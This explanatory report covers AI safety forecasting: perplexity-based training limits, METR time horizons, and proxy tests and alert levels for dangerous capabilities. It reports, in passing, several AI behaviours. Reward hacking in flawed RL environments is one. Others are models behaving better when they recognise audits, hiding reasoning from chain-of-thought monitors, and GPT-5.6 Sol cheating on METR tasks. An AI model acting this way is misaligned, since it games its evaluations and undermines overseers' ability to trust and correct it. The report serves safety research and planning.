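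He then lists what OpenAI's models could do at different values. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use written step-by-step reasoning well. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and solutions to long-standing questions began to come in quick succession when it switched to a model at about 0.76. He expects more abilities of this importance between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

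Because of that last worry, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit. He thinks this is urgent because AI could do for pre-training research what it has just done for mathematics, perhaps as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring would keep up.

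PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that the proposal lacks a first limit and a date. It also does not define the milestone or specify who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### What the numbers mean

Perplexity is easier to picture than its logarithm. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. Raising the base of the logarithm to the published value gives the perplexity. OpenAI's essay does not state the base, but it treats log-perplexity as the same thing as cross-entropy loss, which standard machine-learning software computes with the natural logarithm. The base is therefore probably $e$,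 which would make GPT-3.5's perplexity $e^{0.99}$, or 2.69. With base 2, it would be 1.99.

The table uses natural logarithms. The error figures and the scores on Anthropic's version of the ability index come from 机器之心, except for the rounded error figures from Pachocki's essay. The value for GPT-5.6 Sol is approximate and based on Microsoft's statement that the model is in the same range as one of Microsoft's own models.

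| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | 2.27 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | |
| Expected window for new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | |

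In four years, OpenAI's models have gone from choosing among the equivalent of 2.7 tokens to choosing among 2.1. Small differences per token multiply across a passage, so for 100 tokens of code, a model with a prediction error of 0.76 assigns the correct text a probability about 3.3 million times as high as a model with an error of 0.91 does.

Pachocki gets the window for new abilities by extrapolating from recent progress. The window includes a perplexity of exactly 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss, but there is no known reason why anything should happen at that point, and he doesn't claim one.

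### How fast the error is falling

METR examined OpenAI's data two days after the essay appeared. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of the released models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after that. At the newer rate, OpenAI would get from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the older rate, it would need about 17 and 28 months. A limit in this range could therefore take effect in early 2027 or not until 2029, depending on which rate holds.

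The cause of the acceleration helps predict whether it will continue. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, though AI contributed to the design of its latest models. A forum post in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that METR should have started from a more mundane explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, part of the drop is a one-off and the slope should flatten. The post presents this as the default hypothesis rather than an established fact, which seems about right because it fits the public record and needs no new mechanism.

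The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could also distort the curve. Suppose a model's total error on a file is 240. The average error per token is 0.80 if the tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and 0.96 if it cuts the file into 250, although the model predicts the file equally well. OpenAI's essay does not mention a correction for this. The change could affect the comparison with the oldest models but not the fall during 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

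### Ability that leaves the error unchanged

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls prediction error an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures in return, but he objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

In the table, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same prediction error, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the ability index. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training improve by 6 points a year, so a 22-point gain would have taken more than three years at that pace. A prediction error limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a prediction error of 0.279 on the scale in Anthropic's data, but their scores rise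 from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

Pachocki concedes the point in his essay, writing that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capabilities without reducing perplexity. A partial defence, which he doesn't spell out, is that if reinforcement learning only draws out capabilities a model gained in pre-training, prediction error measures the model's potential, and GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 with the same further training. Potential is arguably the right thing to measure for an early warning, because somebody may draw it out later. But the warning would have to come at GPT-4o, nearly a year before anyone could see from o3 how much a model with that prediction error could do. Nobody knew in 2024 how large a margin to leave for reinforcement learning, and how much more it will add is still unknown.

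The two measures agree better when a company's later training changes little from one model to the next. Anthropic's three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 have errors of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, and scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. The released Opus 5.5 is an exception even in this period, with a higher error (0.243) than the August model but also a higher score (177.4). 机器之心 reports that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham likewise found no speed-up in OpenAI's ability scores to match the one in its prediction error.

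### Few points, different scales and an unknown floor

The connection between error and danger is even harder to establish. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values, and the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted it. OpenAI published 13 values, all from one company, and matched abilities to a handful of them afterwards. The results on AISI's simulated company network fit the pattern: GPT-5.6 Sol, with an error of about 0.82, failed every time, and GPT-6.2 Astra, with an error of 0.761, succeeded every time. But many other things changed between those two models, including their later training. Thezvi makes the same complaint about the mathematics, arguing that everything has been improving over time, so two things that improved together need not be cause and effect.

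A shared limit also needs a shared scale, which only two companies have so far. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which can be compared with OpenAI's results because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to its evaluation text. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called that access a special case. He suggested that other companies report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the file's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens, so that differences between tokenizers don't affect the comparison. They would still need a common set of texts that none of them had trained on. Anthropic measures on its own data in its own units, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that its curve can therefore be compared with OpenAI's only in shape. Pachocki expects companies to find ways to compare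 base models once they have agreed to be open about them. Thezvi would first have each company publish only the path of its own models.

Whatever units a company uses for prediction error, it may not know how close its model is to the floor, the error that remains because some of the text is unpredictable ($E$ in the scaling law). Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is for its own code. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.76 to 0.72. That is a quarter of the possible improvement if the floor is 0.60, but two thirds if it is 0.70. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, limits set at equal steps of prediction error would allow larger and larger jumps in ability as the model approached the floor, when caution mattered most.

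### What a limit would encourage

Prediction error has been a reliable measure partly because researchers had every reason to minimize it. A limit on it would give them a reason to keep it high. Kaplan thinks this would be easy and nearly free, because customers pay for the finished product and never see the base model's error. For example, developers usually make a model's updates smaller towards the end of pre-training, which lowers the error noticeably. A company could postpone part of that step until reinforcement learning, which would raise the base model's error without making the final model worse. It could also train with a different objective. By contrast, a company could only look weaker on an index of finished models' abilities by selling a worse product or lying about its results. Pachocki's essay doesn't include gaming among the four difficulties it lists.

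Kaplan also fears that limiting only pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and a flaw in one can teach a model to maximise its reward by any means. The company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents. Its automated audits for misaligned behaviour are also consistent with Kaplan's concern about smaller models. Across four recent models, those with larger base models had lower, and therefore better, misalignment scores, ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

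That evidence is weak, as Kaplan says himself, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better only for the audit. Pachocki, by contrast, worries that models with lower prediction error can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls the content of its written reasoning better than earlier models did, but he expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. The two companies thus disagree about which stage of training creates the greater risk, and neither has published data that would settle the question.

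Pachocki and Kaplan are closer on how to use prediction error. Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and 机器之心 reports that Kaplan would keep prediction error as an early warning. Kaplan would add the finished model's abilities, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have companies wait some days after training a new model before using it for AI research, so that testers have time to examine it.

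## Extrapolating capability trends to a danger threshold

Prediction error can fall for years without anyone knowing which dangerous ability will come next. Scores on practical tasks are more directly related to the danger. To extrapolate from them, a forecaster chooses a measure of ability, fits a growth rate to past models' results, decides where the danger threshold lies on the same scale, and calculates when the fitted line will reach it.

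Forecasters most often use METR's time horizon to extrapolate capability trends. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the successful times to get each task's length. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has this form:

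$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, that chance is one half.

METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks and 9% of 160-hour tasks. The first figure is consistent with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which the technology writer Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours.

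A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, which models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance at every such task. METR looked at how GPT-5, which then had a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for danger because an attacker can often try again. If every attempt at a 160-hour task had an independent 9% chance of success, there would be an 85% chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed. In practice, more attempts would help with only some tasks.

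### From a growth rate to a date

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters describe the growth by its doubling time, $T$. If the horizon is $H_0$ on date $t_0$, it reaches a threshold $H^*$ on the date

$$t^* = t_0 + T\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}.$$

In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from AISI and Anthropic are around four months.

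Suppose a planner sets the danger threshold at 160 hours, or four working weeks. Going from 16 hours to 160 takes 3.3 doublings, which is about 10 months if each doubling takes 89 days, 13 months if it takes four months, and 21 months if it takes 196 days. The table counts from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and also includes thresholds of 80 and 320 hours.

| Doubling time | 80 hours | 160 hours | 320 hours |
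|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | October 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| 4 months | January 2027 | May 2027 | September 2027 |
| 196 days | July 2027 | January 2028 | August 2028 |

Misplacing the threshold by a factor of two moves the projected date by one doubling time, which is three months at the fastest rate and more than six at the slowest. An error that large is easy to make. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners revise their assumptions once AI can complete "multiweek software engineering projects" on its own. "Multiweek" could mean two weeks of work (80 hours) or four (160 hours), a difference of one doubling.

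The choice of growth rate matters even more here because it changes the projected date for reaching 160 hours by almost a year. Each rate is also uncertain. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts the threshold 12 to 18 months away.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 11 months at the fastest rate. Fitting a line through many models averages out some of this error, but all the models are tested on the same tasks, so a flaw in the tasks affects the whole line.

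When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. Its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed much of that easier range in 2024, which may have inflated the growth rate since then. But this can't explain all of the acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already past the easier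 range, had a horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of more than five hours nine months later. That implies a doubling time of about 113 days, still much shorter than 196 days.

The forecaster also has to assume that growth will stay exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR avoids curves that level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in the early data would give very different ceilings. Growth could also speed up if AI does more of the work of improving AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and found that its ability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders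 can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

### How past forecasts turned out

METR's original trend was too slow. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 and assumed the long-run doubling time would have expected a horizon of a little over three hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out a year later. METR measured 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval was above the forecast. The 89-day doubling time would have predicted 15 hours, but METR calculated it only in January 2026, when it already had nearly all of the year's data. The original paper mentioned that the trend might have accelerated in 2024.

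Some people expected even faster progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments for very fast progress that he had considered reasonable. Such progress could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days. Extrapolating at that rate from GPT-5's horizon gives eight hours in April 2026, or in January using METR's revised figure for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, at least by METR's central estimate. Over those six months, extrapolating the recent trend was therefore fairly accurate, and more accurate than extrapolating the long-run trend or expecting a sudden acceleration.

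AISI applies the same idea to hacking, measuring tasks by how long they take a human expert. It first estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months. A tenfold increase takes 27 months at the first rate and 16 at the second, so a planner who had relied on the first estimate would have 11 fewer months to prepare than expected. Two later models exceeded both trends, which suggests that even 16 months may be too long an estimate.

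Researchers can also forecast a model's score on a practical test from its general capability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) used release dates to predict how highly future models would rank in head-to-head comparisons judged by people, then used those rankings to predict test scores. It forecast that by early 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and that agents without specialised scaffolding or much elicitation would solve 54%.

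Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 81% by Anthropic's account, and about 74% with a very simple scaffold. The forecast for the best agents was slightly too high, and the forecast for basic ones was 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between the two kinds of agent, but it was about seven. They had warned that their method left out recent gains from longer reasoning and might be too conservative. Developers had since trained models to do much of what used to require a specialised scaffold. For a safety planner, an error in the basic score is worse than a similar error in the top score, because the basic score reflects what people can do with little skill or effort.

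Simple trends have generally predicted AI test results better than expert judgement has. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) and AI experts how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Two companies' models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

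The institute also asked experts about a measure much closer to a real danger, a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In the study it published in July 2025, most of them thought that no AI would match a team of leading virologists on this test before 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Forecasts of broader milestones are harder to score because most of the predicted dates have not yet arrived. In spring 2026, the institute's panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical job, assuming it arrives this century. The institute has since said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in November that he expects 2027 to bring an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.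 Sarma and colleagues find that such disagreement persists even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data. They also note that the median date for human-level AI in a large survey of researchers moved 13 years earlier between two rounds a year apart.

### When models outgrow the tests

A good estimate of a time horizon requires tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and METR has been running out of tasks that models can't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set take a person eight hours or more, and only five take 16 or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the others. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. The example in the table starts at that 16-hour limit. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours instead of 16,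 every date in the table is one doubling time too late.

How cheating is scored matters more near this ceiling, because a few long tasks determine the result. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. A third way of scoring gave 71 hours. With a danger threshold of 160 hours, the model could be anywhere from almost four doublings short of the threshold to already past it. Counting cheating as failure seems natural for measuring honest work, but a model that finds an unauthorised way to reach its goal may be showing the kind of ability that a hacking evaluation is meant to measure.

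METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

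### Sudden jumps

Even a well-measured trend can miss a jump on a particular task. AISI's forecast that no 2026 model would break into the Zero Energy network failed this way. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, but GPT-6 Astra, released only eight weeks later, got in on every run it finished. AISI's faster trend would lengthen a model's horizon by only about a third in that time. On METR's curve with $\beta$ at 1, that would raise a 9% chance of success to 12%.

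One network is only one task, so this result can't show that the overall trend has jumped. GPT-5.6 Sol may have got stuck at a single obstacle that GPT-6 Astra could overcome every time, much as GPT-5 always succeeded at some of METR's tasks and always failed at others. But greater reliability wasn't the only change. Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy, unlike AISI's earlier networks, contained no weak path for models to find. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its networks before.

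The jump also came soon after the previous milestone. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out five months later, which is about one doubling at AISI's faster rate. To predict the date correctly from the trend, a forecaster would have had to assume that the hardened network was only about twice as difficult as the weak one.

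### From a general trend to a specific danger

When tests run out, forecasters can use a general index of ability instead. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The scores of o1 and GPT-6.2 Astra are 34 points apart, which by this rule is almost seven doublings in two years, or one every three and a half months. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index in a similar way to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

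Naam thinks such estimates are badly misleading about real work. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The horizons predicted from the index were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A 33-fold error is five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months.

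Part of this gap arises because METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to it. Naam notes that someone who knows the field could be up to ten times as fast, which would still leave a gap of at least threefold. METR's tasks are also much tidier than everyday work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing far more slowly than the forecasts assume, but this depends on the success rate used to measure it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16.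 This calculation is rough because it uses only two data points each for March and October, and the 80% horizon is far below the shortest tasks in the data. But it shows how Naam, who looks at 80% success, can find near-stagnation in a period when the 50% horizon more than doubled. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so a forecaster using only those tasks would not expect the difference.

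The right success rate for a danger threshold depends on the danger. A criminal who can attack many companies, or the same one repeatedly, may be satisfied with a model that usually fails. A model has to be reliable to sabotage research without getting caught, because one clumsy attempt could give it away. Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

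Trends from software tasks probably transfer best to hacking. A break-in has a clear outcome, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on similar problems. In research, by contrast, it can take months to find out whether a new direction was a good choice. METR's tasks don't include handling pathogens in a laboratory, so a forecaster who extends its trend to biological weapons has to assume that skill in software and skill in biology improve together. That assumption would fail if training improved only one of them.

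### Planning with a rough date

Sarma and colleagues think forecasts are useful despite errors like these, as long as planners use them to choose which scenarios to prepare for and don't treat them as precise predictions. They point out that military planners prepare for a conflict without first agreeing on how likely it is. Their report summarizes the field and doesn't present new evidence. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised. The researchers also concede that forecasters have few resolved predictions from which to judge their own accuracy.

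In the table, a model reaches the 160-hour threshold between January 2027 and January 2028. If a company needs eight months to improve its security, it had to start in May 2026 to be ready for the earliest date, and it can wait until May 2027 if it plans for the latest. The forecast doesn't show which date is right, but both are too soon to leave the work until the 2030s. If the company starts early, it will have the new security measures in place at most a year before they are needed. The next step is to turn the growth rate into a safety margin, which requires an estimate of how far a model might advance between two tests.

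A rough date is much less useful for deciding whether to halt work on an existing model. That decision depends on whether that model has crossed the threshold, which a forecast with a year's uncertainty can't establish.

The National Cyber Security Centre used a rough date for preparation after the Zero Energy result. According to Help Net Security, AISI's work suggests that models with published weights are four to six months behind the leading ones, so the centre expects openly available models with hacking abilities similar to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. Counting four to six months from Astra's release would put them between January and March. The centre told organisations to fix security flaws within hours rather than days, to take offline any internet-facing system they can't fix or monitor, and to rehearse their response to an attack. Those measures would also help against human attackers,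 so they would be useful even if the models came later than expected.

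## Proxy tests and safety margins

Only a test can establish whether a particular model has crossed a danger threshold, but companies can rarely test for a dangerous capability directly. A company cannot have a novice build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps, and attacking a working power grid would be a crime. Companies therefore rely on proxy tests, which are cheaper, faster or safer substitutes for a direct test.

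Every proxy test leaves out part of what it stands in for. A high score on biology questions doesn't show that a novice could carry out the model's advice, and simulated company networks often have no defenders. Short programming tasks use many of the same skills as long projects, but they don't require the model to keep its work coherent for weeks.

Speed is another reason to use proxies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs automated tests that can keep up. OpenAI also runs slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things. In a deep dive, experts may try to get dangerous help from the model, or an outside organisation may run a laboratory study.

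### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A proxy test is most useful when the dangerous act requires the skill it tests. A model that cannot solve simple hacking exercises will not break into a hardened network, so failing the exercises can rule out that danger. Passing them does not show that the model could carry out a real attack, which also takes other skills. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, acknowledges this limit for some of its tests.

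Failure on a proxy test can be much stronger evidence than success, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that 98% of dangerous models would succeed at its proxy test, as would 40% of harmless ones. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to 0.8%. If it succeeds, the chance rises only to 38%. A few generations later, models have improved and 90% of harmless ones succeed too. Success now raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%.

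OpenAI's procedure has the same asymmetry. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the High or Critical level. If a model stays below these thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, may conclude that the model has not reached that level and recommend nothing further. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive. Low scores can therefore end the inquiry without a deep dive, which is a good reason to set the thresholds low and accept more false alarms.

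Failure on a proxy test is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks if testers did too little to elicit the model's abilities, or if the model could cause the same harm by another route. A model that cannot write an attack on a browser may still get into a network with a stolen password. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI plans to handle this by improving elicitation or by assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

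### When models succeed at every proxy

A few years ago, tests for dangerous capabilities were so easy that passing them proved little. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about Google DeepMind's testing, Phuong (2024) explained that the company's hacking tests were exercises designed mainly for entertainment and training. She wanted tests "at threshold", hard enough that success would convince people to take drastic action. Without such tests, a company whose model passes everything cannot tell whether the model has the dangerous capability.

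OpenAI was in this position with Astra for 25 days in August 2026. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was not conclusive, because the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser component. During this test Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a file, and it combined several new flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. OpenAI then concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

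That conclusion still took some judgement, because the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system. Results from a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, suggest that the ability extends to many flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. But people worked alongside the model, and the threshold requires a model to succeed without human intervention.

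Testers can let a model hack machines they own, but they can't safely let it carry out the dangerous act in biology. Google DeepMind describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios as highly uncertain because so little historical and empirical data exists. The closest safe substitute for a direct biological test is a trial in which novices attempt similar laboratory work with and without a model's help.

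### A laboratory trial as a check on biology tests

Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks, like those needed to produce a virus, with or without language models from mid-2025. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were split as evenly as possible, that is four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

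So few people finished that the trial cannot measure precisely how much the models helped. A rough calculation from these counts gives a range of possible effects, from cutting the completion rate by more than three quarters to nearly tripling it. Hong and colleagues got a somewhat more precise estimate by pooling the individual tasks. They estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely effect is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit or a slight handicap.

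The absolute numbers are more informative. Even allowing for chance, probably no more than about one in eight assisted novices could finish the sequence under these conditions. So the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

Question-based tests had been much more alarming. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored most of the expert virologists who took the same test of laboratory troubleshooting. A company relying on that test alone could have concluded that anyone with a chatbot now had expert help. The trial suggests that novices can't use much of the model's expertise. They may not notice what has gone wrong, may describe it badly, or may lack the manual skill to follow good advice. The test doesn't capture these difficulties because it gives the model a clear description of the problem and doesn't require anyone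 to act on the answer.

The question sets are still useful. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work probably cannot guide a novice through it, so a low score can rule the danger out. Once models began to score well, the questions stopped giving reassurance, as any proxy would, but the high scores did not prove that the danger had arrived.

The trial does not show what later models can do. A modest benefit per task could matter more as models improve, because small gains multiply over a sequence of tasks. If a model raised the success rate of each of three tasks by a factor of 1.4, completions of the whole sequence would rise by a factor of about 2.7. The result also may not apply to more experienced people, and OpenAI's High level for biology concerns anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A trial that reports more than half a year after the models came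 out can show which proxies to trust, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release those models.

### Alert levels in practice

An alert level is a test score set below the danger threshold, so that a company has time to prepare after a model reaches the alert level. Google DeepMind calls its danger thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It introduced "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In a later update, Google DeepMind (2025) still called these evaluations the core of its risk assessment and said it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, it added another set of levels in some areas, called Tracked Capability Levels.

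Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking, but Google judged that it did not give attackers enough help to reach the critical level. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at hacking, but Google again judged that it did not reach the critical level, according to the model card that ConductAtlas quotes. Google said it was continuing to apply safeguards in this area.

The first of these alerts gave Google reason to prepare. The second added little, since a more capable successor was always likely to set off the alarm again. After a first alert, a company needs to know how much of the safety margin is left, which a yes-or-no alarm cannot show.

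Phuong described one way to measure how close a model is to completing a task it still fails. When the model gets stuck, it proposes several next steps and a person picks the best one. Choosing one of eight options supplies three bits of information, so four such choices add up to 12 bits of help. If the next model needs only six bits, the testers can plot the decline and estimate when a model will need no help. Phuong said very little work was going into such estimates at the time.

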